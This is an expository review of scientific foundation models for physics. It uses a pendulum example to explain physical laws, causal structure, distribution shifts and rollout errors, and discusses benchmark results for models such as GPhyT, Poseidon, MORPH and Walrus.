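# Scientific foundation models with built-in physics and causal structure, and how far they generalise

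## What it means to build physics or causes into a model

Scientific foundation models are large neural networks that researchers pretrain on many simulations or measurements and then reuse for new problems, from fluid flow and weather to the behaviour of atoms and cells. Many learn from data alone, but others also have scientific knowledge built in, such as a governing equation, a conserved quantity, a symmetry or a set of causes and effects. Fitting a network to data doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate under conditions the data didn't cover, whereas the right physical law still holds there. Researchers hope that a model with the law built in will stay accurate beyond its training data.

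A pendulum is simple enough to show every idea involved. Its state at any moment consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. With a rod of length ℓ, gravity g and no friction, they change according to

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −(g/ℓ) sin θ.

This is an ordinary differential equation, a rule for how quantities change in time. A numerical solver uses it to compute the swing in many small time steps.

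### Pretraining, surrogates and rollouts

A surrogate is a learned model that stands in for a slower numerical simulation. For the pendulum, it could be a network, trained on a few hundred simulated swings, that takes θ and ω and returns their values a tenth of a second later. The pendulum doesn't need a surrogate because its solver is already fast, but one is useful for turbulence or climate, where a detailed simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days.

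To build a foundation model, one would pretrain a single large network on pendulums of many lengths, springs, orbits and much else, then adapt it. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) quotes the Stanford researchers who coined the term, who define it as any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. Adapting usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as fifty recorded swings of one laboratory pendulum. Zero-shot use applies the pretrained model to a new task without this further training. *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (2026) treats the advantage of fine-tuning over training from random initial weights as well established for many tasks in the physical sciences. Most demonstrations of this advantage involve little data, though some recent ones find a benefit even with millions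 of training examples.

In *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) complain that many papers call a model a foundation model without showing that it carries over to different physical systems. Their definition requires broad training data and the ability to generalise widely without retraining from scratch or changing the model's structure. They list respect for physical laws and reliable extrapolation as desirable but not required. By this definition, a foundation model need not contain any physics beyond what it learns from its data.

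A surrogate that predicts one step can forecast further if it takes its own output as the next input: x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), and so on. Such a forecast is a rollout. Its accumulated error is the gap between forecast and truth after many steps, while its one-step error is what the network adds in a single step from wherever it happens to be. *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) connects the two with an inequality:

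‖δₙ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖eₙ‖ + L‖δₙ‖

Here δₙ is the accumulated error after n steps, eₙ is the one-step error at that point, and L bounds how much the true dynamics can widen the gap between two states in one step. L is a property of the physical system, so training does not change it. Near the bottom of a pendulum's swing, these gaps hardly grow, and errors mostly add up. Near the upright position, errors grow exponentially, and with a one-metre rod a small error grows roughly five-hundredfold in two seconds.

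*Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025) reports that, on a 100-frame rollout of shallow-water flow, its own model's relative error grew from 0.0024 at frame 50 to 0.0035 at frame 100, while that of the older DPOT-S grew from 0.0031 to 0.0051. To limit this growth, researchers often train a surrogate on its own predictions as well as on true states. In *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), several such methods improved rollouts, but one of them, pushforward training, markedly worsened single-step predictions.

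A low accumulated error can also mislead. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, simulated a chaotic two-dimensional flow and, at each step, ran the true solver from the network's predicted state to separate the error the network had just added from the error carried over from earlier steps. A Fourier neural operator, a network that processes a field through its spatial frequencies, had the smallest accumulated error of the models tested over the first 100 steps, but some of its forecasts blew up after step 140. In the worst case, 50 of 256 did. Between steps 60 and 100, the accumulated error of those 50 was almost the same as that of the forecasts that survived, although their one-step error had been higher all along. The true dynamics had been shrinking the error carried over from earlier steps, which hid the larger errors being added at each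 step.

### Laws, symmetries and causes

Many scientific problems concern fields, which have a value at every point in space, and their laws are partial differential equations (PDEs). Warm the pivot of the pendulum and heat travels down the rod. The temperature u at position x and time t then obeys the heat equation,

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²,

which says that a point warms when its surroundings are on average hotter than it is, at a rate that the material's constant α sets. To forecast the temperature one also needs the starting profile and the conditions at the two ends.

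Under a conservation law, some total stays constant. For a frictionless pendulum with a bob of mass m, that total is the energy, E = ½mℓ²ω² + mgℓ(1 − cos θ), so dE/dt = 0. Under a symmetry, transforming a situation transforms its outcome in a matching way. The mirror image of a swing is also a possible swing, so the true one-step map f satisfies f(−θ, −ω) = −f(θ, ω). A network with this property is equivariant under reflection. Air drag removes energy and a steady side wind breaks the mirror symmetry, so a model with energy conservation built in would necessarily be wrong under drag, as would a reflection-equivariant model in a side wind.

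Causal structure concerns what happens when someone interferes. Take a pendulum clock. A warm room lengthens the rod, and a longer rod swings more slowly. With τ for the room's temperature above some reference and T for the period of small swings, two equations describe the clock:

ℓ = ℓ₀(1 + aτ),  T = 2π√(ℓ/g).

Together they form a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its direct causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), such equations are causal because of how interventions are handled. To set a variable from outside, one replaces its equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the owner turns the nut under the bob to fix ℓ at one metre, ℓ = 1 m replaces the first equation, and the second still gives the new period.

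Observing the same length, rather than setting it, would have given the owner different information. In the clock's records a long rod goes with a warm room, so a network could learn to predict the temperature from the rod's length. That prediction fails once someone turns the nut, because lengthening a rod does not heat a room. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses the textbook example of a barometer. A falling needle predicts bad weather, but pushing the needle does not change the weather. Causal modellers write do(ℓ = 1) for setting the length to 1, to distinguish it from observing that the length is 1.

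*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. Physical models, in the form of differential equations, and causal models can predict the effects of interventions, whereas purely statistical models can predict outcomes only while experimental conditions stay fixed. But the paper's table lists only statistical models as clearly able to learn from data, with a question mark against the others. People try to combine statistical models with physical or causal ones because of this trade-off. This is difficult in large part because data may fit several causal models equally well, which is called the identifiability problem.

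Physics and causality overlap more than their separate literatures suggest. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that one can read causal structure from a differential equation, since its right-hand side lists what determines each variable's immediate future. The equation must describe the actual mechanism, though, and one that merely reproduces the observed time course may not qualify. In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) model an intervention on such a system by adding a force that pulls a variable towards a target value, then letting the force become infinitely strong. For a chain of masses and springs with friction, holding one mass in place sends the others to new resting positions, which the remaining equations predict. Similarly, holding a pendulum's bob at 20° fixes its angle at 20° and its angular velocity at zero,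 so the usual equations for both no longer apply.

### Where structure can enter

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed ways of adding prior knowledge and sorted them by the stage of the learning process at which the knowledge comes in. Watson, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning with Physics Knowledge for Prediction*, use a similar division into datasets, objectives and models. For scientific foundation models it helps to separate five places.

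Changing the training data is the least intrusive way to build physics or causes into a model. One can simulate more pendulums, add the mirror image of every swing, or include runs in which somebody grabs the bob, so that the data cover interventions as well as undisturbed motion.

Physics can also be built into a model through its inputs. A network that receives only a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω must infer the rod's length from the motion. Adding the length ℓ and gravitational acceleration g to the inputs gives it this information directly. The inputs can also include an encoding of the whole equation, as *Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators* (2025) does.

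The loss is the quantity that training makes small. Besides the misfit to data it can include a penalty for breaking a known law:

loss = data misfit + λ × violation of the law.

For the pendulum, the violation could be the square of dω/dt + (g/ℓ) sin θ, which is zero for any motion that obeys the pendulum's equation. For a PDE, the quantity being squared is called the PDE residual. Computing it requires no recorded answers, as von Rueden and colleagues note, so the penalty can also apply at points without data.

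Physics can be built into a model's architecture, which is the structure of its network. For example, a network that models a pendulum can output an energy instead of the next state, and a fixed rule can then move the pendulum so that this energy stays constant. The designer can also arrange the layers so that mirrored inputs always give mirrored outputs.

Finally, a conventional solver can run alongside the network. The solver computes the gravity term, which physicists know exactly, and the network supplies only the missing terms, such as air drag.

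A penalty in the loss is a soft constraint, which discourages violations but still allows them. A hard constraint is a design that makes violations impossible, up to rounding error. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review, explains that a soft constraint steers the search within the set of functions a network could represent, while a hard constraint changes that set. Soft methods therefore don't guarantee that a trained model will meet the constraints, as *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The *HardNet++* method makes small, repeated corrections to each output until it meets the constraints to a chosen tolerance.

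Choosing λ is also difficult because a penalty can greatly reduce accuracy while only slightly improving compliance with the constraints. In a chemical distillation problem from *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025), a network with no penalty had a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ but violated the known constraints by 0.239 on average. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the weight that gave the best fit, the error rose to 2.4 × 10⁻³ and the average violation fell only to 0.205.

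Hard constraints guarantee only the properties the designer specified. For example, a network that exactly conserves an energy it has learned may still be wrong, because the learned energy may differ from the system's true energy.

### Five kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in training and in use, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means outside the range or kind of conditions that training covered. Both terms are too broad to be useful alone. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation* (2025) observes that shifts in physical systems are rarely arbitrary because they come from changes in physical conditions, so one can sort them by what changed. For example, the training data might contain short rods (0.5 to 1 metre) swinging up to 20° and long rods (1 to 2 metres) swinging between 20°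 and 40°, all on Earth and without friction.

| Shift | What the pendulum model then faces |
|---|---|
| New starting conditions | A release from 90° |
| New parameter values | A rod of 5 metres |
| New combinations of familiar conditions | A half-metre rod swinging to 35° |
| New equation | Air drag, which adds a term −cω |
| Changed law or intervention | Gravity that pushes upwards, or a hand that holds the bob |

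Even new starting conditions can make a flexible network fail. In *PHDME* (2026), a neural ODE, which learns a system's rate of change from data, closely reproduced the wave patterns of its training runs but failed from starting states it had not seen. A model with energy-based structure remained fairly accurate. *Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators* varied the coefficients of two wave-like equations and found that error stayed low well beyond the training range. It separately tested Burgers' equation, which was absent from training. Unfamiliar coefficients and unfamiliar equations are different challenges, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

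In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test new combinations of familiar conditions separately from conditions outside the training range. They arrange test conditions in a five-by-five grid, with the complexity of the starting field on one axis and the amount of change between successive frames on the other. Training covers only three cells on the diagonal. Some of the other cells combine familiar values in new ways, and others go outside the training range on one or both axes. Out-of-range changes between frames increased errors much more than out-of-range starting fields did. In the hardest cells, errors were seven to eight times as large as in the training cells. The table's rows are therefore not in order of difficulty, because distance from the training conditions within a row also matters.

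Testing a model on a new equation usually means adding a term to the equations it was trained on. *pADAM* (2026) trained a generative model on diffusion, on transport by a flow and on the two together, then tested it on a system with an added chemical reaction. Error in the final state grew with the reaction rate. The model was also given scattered observations of the new system to guide its predictions, which makes this an easier test than forecasting from the starting state alone.

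A changed law alters one mechanism of a familiar system and leaves the rest the same. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, trained models on three bodies that attract one another and then reversed the sign of gravity. Formally this is only a new value of g, but it belongs in its own row because data containing only attraction doesn't show what repulsion looks like. The prediction therefore has to come from an assumption about how g enters the force.

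Their results also show that different kinds of built-in physics help with different problems. A model that conserved a learned energy stayed bounded over 2,000 steps, a hundred times its training horizon, but still predicted attraction after the reversal. Making the force proportional to g produced the correct reversal but did not improve stability. It is therefore useful to ask which kinds of structure help with which shifts, and whether more data or a larger model would have done as well. More data and larger models do not always help. Chu and colleagues compared pretrained models with models of the same size trained from scratch, and pretraining increased the error in 37.5% of the pairings of architecture and equation. Larger pretrained versions did worse than the smallest one in a quarter of cases.

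## Models that learn dynamics from simulation data alone

Most foundation models for PDEs receive no equation. Their developers train a single network on simulations of many systems to predict later frames from earlier ones, where a frame is a snapshot of every field, such as velocity and pressure, on a grid of points. The network has to learn the physics it needs from these examples. If it can then forecast unfamiliar systems well, building in physical laws may be unnecessary, so these models are the natural baseline for models with built-in laws.

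### MPP, DPOT and Poseidon

MPP (Multiple Physics Pretraining) and DPOT (a "denoising operator transformer"), two influential models from 2024, each predict the next frame of a simulation from a run of recent frames. Both are transformers, networks that split their input into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. DPOT is also trained with noise added to its input frames, so that it learns to predict from slightly wrong frames, as it must in a rollout, when its own predictions become its input.

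Poseidon takes a single frame and a lead time t and outputs the state a time t later. Its training uses the fact that, under the equations, evolving a state for a time s and then for a time t gives the same result as evolving it for s + t. Any frame of a simulation can therefore be the input and any later frame the target. A simulation with 21 frames gives 210 such pairs, compared with 20 pairs of neighbouring frames.

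Poseidon's pretraining set was fairly narrow. According to *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026), it held about 80,000 simulations of incompressible and compressible fluid flow, all with the same four variables on a 128 × 128 grid. The developers then fine-tuned the model on 15 tasks outside that set, including flows with added gravity, wave propagation and steady flow around an aerofoil. Other researchers have since fine-tuned it with a penalty on the PDE residual, which adds the governing equation to its training.

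A model that sees only one frame can lack the information it needs to identify a system's dynamics. For example, the length of a pendulum's rod can't be determined from its angle and angular velocity at one instant, but it can be from their values at two instants. A model with several input frames could in principle work out which rule is in force, and GPhyT is designed around this idea.

### GPhyT step by step

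In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Wessling and Baek (2025) wanted a model that would work on a new system without fine-tuning. Language models can adapt to a task from a few examples in the prompt, and the General Physics Transformer (GPhyT) uses a short run of earlier frames as its prompt.

The model forecasts from four frames, each with up to five fields: pressure, density, temperature and the two components of velocity. It uses a fixed formula to compute each field's derivatives in space and time and adds them to its input, which helps with sharp fronts such as shock waves. The transformer then divides this input into patches that span both space and time, and every patch can influence every other. It outputs an estimate of ∂X/∂t, the rate at which each field is changing at each point, where X stands for all the fields together.

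A numerical integration step turns this rate into the next frame:

X(t + Δt) = X(t) + Δt · ∂X/∂t

This is the forward Euler method, the simplest integrator. During a rollout, the model adds each new frame to its input and drops the oldest. Wiesner and colleagues also tried a more elaborate integrator, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, and found no significant gain in accuracy. GPhyT therefore has some built-in structure, since it assumes that the next state is the current state plus a rate of change. But its design doesn't specify the rate, so the model could learn one that creates mass from nothing.

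The training set contained 1.8 terabytes of data, about 2.4 million frames. Three of its seven collections came from The Well, a public library of physics simulations. These covered shear flow, shock waves governed by the Euler equations for compressible gas, and convection between a hot and a cold plate. Because they contain few solid objects, the team simulated four more collections, covering flow around obstacles, heat exchange, convection around obstacles, and water pushing air out of a porous material. The team also skipped between one and eight frames at a time when sampling, and rescaled each collection separately. The same values could then represent micrometres and milliseconds or metres and minutes, so the network had to infer the scale from the frames.

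On next-frame prediction for familiar systems, GPhyT's median squared error was one fifth that of a U-Net, a standard image network, and one twenty-ninth that of a Fourier neural operator, both of similar size. Versions of GPhyT given only one input frame did worst, and going from one frame to two brought the largest gain, consistent with the pendulum example. The model still needs a conventional solver or measurements to supply the opening frames.

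The zero-shot tests covered boundaries and systems that were not in GPhyT's training data. These included open boundaries, where fluid can leave the domain without re-entering on the opposite side, as it would at a periodic boundary.

| Test | In training? | Mean squared error, next frame |
|---|---|---|
| Flow around obstacles, symmetric boundary | Yes | 0.00030 |
| Flow around obstacles, periodic boundary | Yes | 0.00053 |
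| Flow around obstacles, open boundary | No | 0.0080 |
| Shock waves, periodic boundary | Yes | 0.0089 |
| Shock waves, open boundary | No | 0.0091 |
| Supersonic flow past an obstacle | No | 0.14 |
| Turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation | No | 0.21 |

For shock waves, opening the boundary raised the single-frame error by only 2%. This is not very surprising, because most of the gas is too far from the edge to be affected within one frame. The two errors also stayed close over a 50-step rollout, which is stronger evidence because the effects of the boundary have time to spread. The obstacle flows are harder to interpret. In the table, the error with an open boundary is 15 to 27 times as large as with the familiar ones, yet Wiesner and colleagues describe it as nearly identical to the symmetric case, so either the table or the description must be wrong.

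Compared with the error on periodic shock waves, the closest familiar case, the error was about 16 times as large on the unfamiliar supersonic flow and about 23 times as large on the unfamiliar cooling layer. The predicted supersonic flow still had a bow shock in roughly the right place, and the predicted cooling layer looked right overall but lacked fine detail. Wiesner and colleagues call both systems entirely new physics, but that description fits only the cooling layer, which has an additional term in its energy equation. The supersonic flow obeys the same Euler equations as the shock waves in training and differs in its speed, obstacle and boundaries.

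Even on familiar systems, rollouts lost fine detail by about step 32, though the large-scale flow stayed coherent to step 50. Wiesner and colleagues acknowledge that the rollouts are far less precise than numerical solvers and not yet good enough for practical engineering.

### MORPH, PDE-FM and Walrus

Later models handle a wider range of data. GPhyT is limited to two-dimensional flow and heat on a fixed grid, whereas MORPH accepts data in one, two or three dimensions with any number of fields. MORPH combines the fields into a single representation and applies attention along each axis of space and time separately, which reduces computation. It was pretrained on six datasets, ranging from one-dimensional gas flow to three-dimensional magnetised fluid.

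*Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues, 2025) presents PDE-FM, an IBM Research model pretrained on twelve datasets from The Well, including simulations of supernova explosions and the aftermath of a neutron-star merger. PDE-FM can also take physical coefficients and boundary conditions as inputs, so it is not a pure case of learning from data alone. Its training recipe allows penalties for breaking a conservation law or the governing equation, but the paper's conclusion lists conservation penalties as future work, so such penalties probably contributed little to the published scores.

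PDE-FM had the lowest error on six of the twelve collections, including thermal convection, where its error was 0.04 against 0.15 for PhysiX, a much larger model. On this scale 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting the field's average everywhere. On a linear acoustics problem a plain Fourier neural operator had an error of 0.0005, about a ninetieth of PDE-FM's, and on a flow of elastic fluid a convolutional network had less than half PDE-FM's error. The test simulations came from the same twelve collections as the training data. The results therefore show that one network can model many systems, but they are little evidence of how well it would predict systems it hasn't seen, although Soares and colleagues describe them as cross-physics generalisation.

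Walrus is larger, with 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it on 19 scenarios from The Well, and it predicts the difference between the last frame and the next one. *Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an encouraging result from related work. Researchers fine-tuned Walrus on a handful of simulations of a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one. When they applied the fine-tuned model to laboratory measurements without further training, its predicted mixing layer grew at a rate within the range seen in experiments.

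### What PhysBiasBench measured

Developers usually test their own models on systems they choose, so the scores are hard to compare. Chu and colleagues published PhysBiasBench in May 2026 to test several models in the same way. It covers eight kinds of dynamics: two reaction–diffusion systems (Fisher–KPP and Gray–Scott), the pattern-forming Swift–Hohenberg equation, Burgers' equation, the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a decaying swirling flow, a similar flow driven by a steady force (Kolmogorov flow), and waves.

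Chu and colleagues tested MPP, DPOT, Poseidon, GPhyT and MORPH, each in four versions that started from random weights or from a small, medium or large pretrained model. They used three training mixtures of equal size, weighted towards simple conditions, towards complex ones, or evenly. The test conditions formed a five-by-five grid of the starting field's complexity against the amount of change between frames. With five forecast lengths, the full design has 5 × 4 × 8 × 3 × 25 × 5 = 60,000 measurements.

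Accuracy varied widely between systems, even in the grid cells that training covered. The error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true field, so predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. The median error for Fisher–KPP was 0.011, while the medium version of MORPH had an error of 1.33 for waves.

Across all pairings of model version and system, the size of the error on the first predicted frame was almost uncorrelated with how fast the error grew. DPOT had the smallest average first-frame error, 0.019, and Poseidon had the largest, 0.072. But over ten frames, Poseidon's error averaged only about twice its first-frame value, while DPOT's averaged more than four times and MORPH's nine times.

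To create shifts in time scale, Chu and colleagues simulated each system once and kept every second, third or fourth frame for training. They tested the models on every frame and on every fifth frame. The equation, the grid and the starting fields stayed the same, and only the apparent speed changed. With a conventional solver, one would only need to change the output times.

These shifts were far from trivial for the learned models. Chu and colleagues divided the error in each shifted cell by the same model's average error in the cells it had trained on. The median ratio was 1.9 for unfamiliar time scales, 1.3 for unfamiliar starting conditions and 1.6 when both were unfamiliar. For waves at an unfamiliar time scale the ratio was around 9, and such cases raised the average for time-scale shifts to 4.8.

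These ratios need careful reading, as a comparison between the training mixtures shows.

| Test cells | Error, mostly simple data | Error, mostly complex data | Ratio, mostly simple data | Ratio, mostly complex data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of familiar conditions | 0.298 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| Unfamiliar starting conditions | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
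| Unfamiliar time scale | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Both unfamiliar | 0.429 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

Training on more complex data reduced the error in every row, but every ratio outside the training cells got worse. The ratio divides a model's error on shifted conditions by its error on familiar ones, so it rises when the familiar error falls by a larger proportion. Suppose a model's error is 0.10 on familiar conditions and 0.40 on shifted ones, a ratio of 4. Better data might cut these errors to 0.05 and 0.30. The ratio would rise to 6, even though the error on shifted conditions fell by a quarter.

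The published ratio of 4.98 for unfamiliar time scales exaggerates the effect. Chu and colleagues computed a ratio for each model and system before averaging, which gives heavy weight to easy systems with tiny baseline errors, such as Fisher–KPP. Dividing the average errors in the table, 0.424 by 0.224, gives a ratio of about 1.9. The raw error is more useful for choosing a model for a particular job. The ratio measures whether the skill a model gains in training carries over to other conditions, and here most of it didn't.

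Larger pretrained models show the same pattern. Across the time-scale and joint shifts, the average ratio was 3.2 for models trained from scratch, 4.2 for small pretrained models and 6.3 for large ones. The larger models had often reduced their error on familiar conditions more than on shifted ones, so the lower ratio for models trained from scratch does not by itself show that they are more robust.

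PhysBiasBench covers only some of the shifts that matter. Each system has a single set of coefficients on a 64 × 64 periodic grid, so the benchmark doesn't test new equations and barely tests new parameter values. Kolmogorov flow is a partial exception because its complexity axis changes the pattern of the driving force. The scores also measure only forecast accuracy, and researchers use separate probes to test whether an accurate model has learned the underlying law.

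### When pretraining makes a model worse

Negative transfer occurs when a pretrained model, after fine-tuning, does worse on a task than the same network trained on that task from scratch. It occurred in 15 of the 40 pairings of architecture and system in PhysBiasBench (37.5%). Pretraining raised the error by 2.3% on average, but the effect varied widely. It cut Poseidon's error by 38% on the decaying flow and roughly tripled it on Fisher–KPP, where Poseidon's errors are small to begin with. MPP had negative transfer most often, on six of the eight systems.

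Increasing model size reduced error inconsistently. The large version was the best of the three pretrained sizes in 23 of the 40 pairings, but error fell at every step up in size in only 18. On waves, the medium MORPH had 50% more error than the small one, while the large MORPH had about a third less. If larger models reliably learned more general physics, one would expect error to fall more steadily with size.

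All eight systems in PhysBiasBench are fairly close to what the models had seen in pretraining. Rautela and colleagues, from the Los Alamos group that built MORPH, chose two problems much further from the pretraining data. In one, a high explosive drives a shock through layers of metal and polymer, and in the other, cracks spread through tungsten. Both produce jumps and sharp edges, whereas the pretraining data consisted mostly of fluids. The task was also unusual because the models had to predict the final frame directly from the first.

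The researchers measured the benefit of pretraining by dividing the test error of a network trained from scratch by that of the fine-tuned one. This ratio peaked at about 2 when training data were scarce and shrank as they added data. They note that Poseidon's and MORPH's developers had both reported larger gains on their own benchmarks. On fracture, pretrained MORPH did worse than MORPH trained from scratch at every training set size, from 4,000 to 64,000 simulations, while Poseidon benefited from pretraining throughout.

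On the explosive problem, MORPH trained from scratch beat fine-tuned Poseidon at every size, which suggests that the choice of network mattered more than the pretraining, though part of the gap may come from the setup. Poseidon accepts only a 128 × 128 grid with four variables, so the researchers shrank the 1120 × 400 images and copied the density into all four slots, while MORPH worked at full resolution. Poseidon was pretrained with velocity and pressure in certain slots, so it can presumably use little of what it learned about them when every slot contains density.

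Neither study explains why earlier training should do harm, but an example from cosmology does, in a much smaller model. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on up to 22,000 simulated universes that follow ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model. They then fine-tuned it on universes with an added feature, such as neutrinos with mass or a modified law of gravity. The network estimates a universe's parameters from a statistical summary of how matter clumps at different scales, and does not forecast anything.

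Pretraining often helped a great deal. When the summary was the power spectrum, which records how strongly matter clumps at each length scale, the pretrained network needed almost ten times fewer of the compute-intensive new simulations to reach a given total error on the neutrino problem. Results for modified gravity were similar. But for the marked power spectrum, a variant far more sensitive to neutrinos, pretraining worsened the estimates of the neutrino mass and σ₈, a measure of how clumpy matter is overall.

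Neutrino mass and σ₈ have similar effects on the data, since massive neutrinos smooth out some of the clumping that σ₈ measures. The pretraining simulations used massless neutrinos, so the network learned to attribute all of these effects to σ₈. During fine-tuning, it had to partly unlearn this before it could attribute any of them to neutrinos. Similarly, a network pretrained on pendulums on Earth would learn to infer a long rod from every slow swing, but on the Moon a slow swing can also result from weak gravity.

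The results also depend on how the network accommodates the new parameter. The best came from a network with spare outputs that were left out of the pretraining loss and given a meaning only during fine-tuning. When the researchers instead froze the pretrained weights and attached a new final part, the frozen network had kept only what was useful for ΛCDM, and even the total error was worse than without pretraining unless they had fewer than about a hundred new simulations.

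These failures limit how much pretraining can be expected to help detect departures from known laws, which is often what scientists most want to do. Even so, the best form of pretraining reduced the total error across all parameters, including for the marked power spectrum. It did harm only on the two parameters for which old and new physics have similar effects.

### What adaptation costs

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it previously handled well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mian and colleagues studied this in Walrus in October 2026. They fine-tuned the model on water flowing past a cylinder, which sheds a regular trail of vortices. They first used simulations of the flow, then laboratory measurements of the same setup, made by photographing tracer particles in the water.

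After only 20 epochs of fine-tuning on the simulated cylinder, Walrus's next-frame error had risen to 35 times its previous value on an acoustics dataset from its pretraining, and to 28 times on a planetary shallow-water flow. For a magnetised fluid it rose by only 7%. Here again the ratios can be misleading, because the largest ones come from datasets on which Walrus had been almost perfect. The largest absolute increase in error was for sound scattering in a maze, from about 0.04 to 0.40.

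Two measurements on the pretrained model together accounted for 82% of the variation in absolute damage. One was how much a dataset changes between frames, since the model has little to lose on a nearly static field. The other was how closely the network's internal activity on that dataset resembled its activity on the cylinder flow. Damage was greater on datasets that shared more of the network with the new task. With only ten datasets, and with the layer for the comparison chosen on the same ten, this is better evidence for a plausible mechanism than for a reliable formula.

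Adapting to the real measurements also made the model worse on the simulated cylinder flow it had just learned, raising its rollout error there from 0.045 to 0.377. Mian and colleagues then mixed some of the simulations back into the training data, a method called replay. When simulations made up only 1% of the mixture, the error was below 0.13 and the model still adapted to the real flow. When they made up more than 60%, the model did better on the simulations than it had before it saw any real data.

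The simulated stage cut the pretrained Walrus's rollout error on the real flow from 3.9 to 0.77 before any training on measurements. After 100 epochs on real data, the error was 0.35 without the simulated stage and 0.32 with it, and the remaining gap lay almost entirely in the later steps of the rollout. Simulation therefore helped most when real data were scarce, which agrees with the results on explosives and fracture.

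Whether the second stage worked depended on how the inputs were rescaled. Walrus normally rescales each input by that input's own typical size, but with this setting its forecasts for the real flow became almost motionless and had no vortices. Mian and colleagues suspect that the scale factors shrank as the rollout went on. Rescaling all inputs by one set of factors for the whole dataset solved the problem.

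The study covers one model and one flow, with a single training run per setting, so the size of these effects elsewhere is unknown. The replay tests also reused only the cylinder simulations, and nobody has yet checked whether similar replay would preserve the model's pretrained performance on acoustics and shallow water. A laboratory can keep the original weights and use the adapted copy only for its own flow, but it then has a specialised model for each experiment, which foundation models were supposed to replace.

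## Using the governing equation as an input and a training signal

People who train a network on simulations usually know the governing equation, because they solved it to make the simulations. They can therefore give the equation to the network as an input, penalise predictions that violate it, or run a solver during training and use its solutions as targets.

### Equations as inputs

The simplest way to put an equation into a network's input is as a list of coefficients. The method in *Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators* uses seven numbers, one for each term that the formula for ∂u/∂t may contain: u, u², ∂u/∂x, u ∂u/∂x, and the second, third and fourth derivatives of u in x. Burgers' equation, a standard model of a wave that steepens into a shock while viscosity smooths it, is

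∂u/∂t = b u ∂u/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x²,

so its list is (0, 0, 0, b, ν, 0, 0).

The network takes the equation's coefficients as input along with the current field. One common method, feature-wise linear modulation, uses a small side network to turn the coefficients into a scale γ and a shift β for each internal channel h, which then becomes γh + β. The same weights can then model either diffusion or waves, depending on the coefficients.

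The researchers trained four designs on four one-dimensional equations and kept Burgers' equation for the test.

| Equation | Coefficient of u ∂u/∂x | Coefficient of ∂²u/∂x² | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korteweg–de Vries | −2 to −1 | None | Third and fourth derivatives |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | −2 to −1 | −2 to −0.5 | Fourth derivative |
| Fisher | None | 0.2 to 5 | u and u² |
| Advection–diffusion | None | 2 to 8 | ∂u/∂x |
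| Burgers (test only) | Present | Positive | None |

All four designs stayed stable and accurate on Burgers' equation over 200 steps, although the training simulations were only 50 steps long. The test is demanding because the only training equation with both of Burgers' terms, Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, has a negative diffusion coefficient, which amplifies ripples instead of smoothing them. A network that imitated that equation would probably have become unstable.

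Still, each term in Burgers' equation had appeared in training with the right sign, so the test is closer to a new combination of familiar conditions than to a wholly new equation. The single-equation baseline networks became unstable, but they were much smaller, and the researchers say the comparison is not head-to-head. The most accurate of the four designs also relied on more than the list, because it corrects the output of a coarse numerical solver that already contains the equation.

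A fixed list can express only what it has slots for. This one has no slot for the pendulum's sin θ, a cubic reaction term u³, a diffusion coefficient that varies in space, a second interacting field or a boundary condition. Adding a slot for u³ would not be enough, because a network trained only with zero in that slot has no basis for predicting the effect of any other value.

*PDEformer* (2024) replaces the list with a computational graph, a diagram of the operations that make up the equation. For the heat equation, one node would stand for the field u, others for its derivatives, one for multiplication by α, and one for the equality of the two sides. Adding a cubic term takes a few more multiplication nodes rather than a new slot. A graph transformer processes the nodes and their connections, and a second network takes any position and time and returns the value of u there, so the answer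 isn't tied to a grid.

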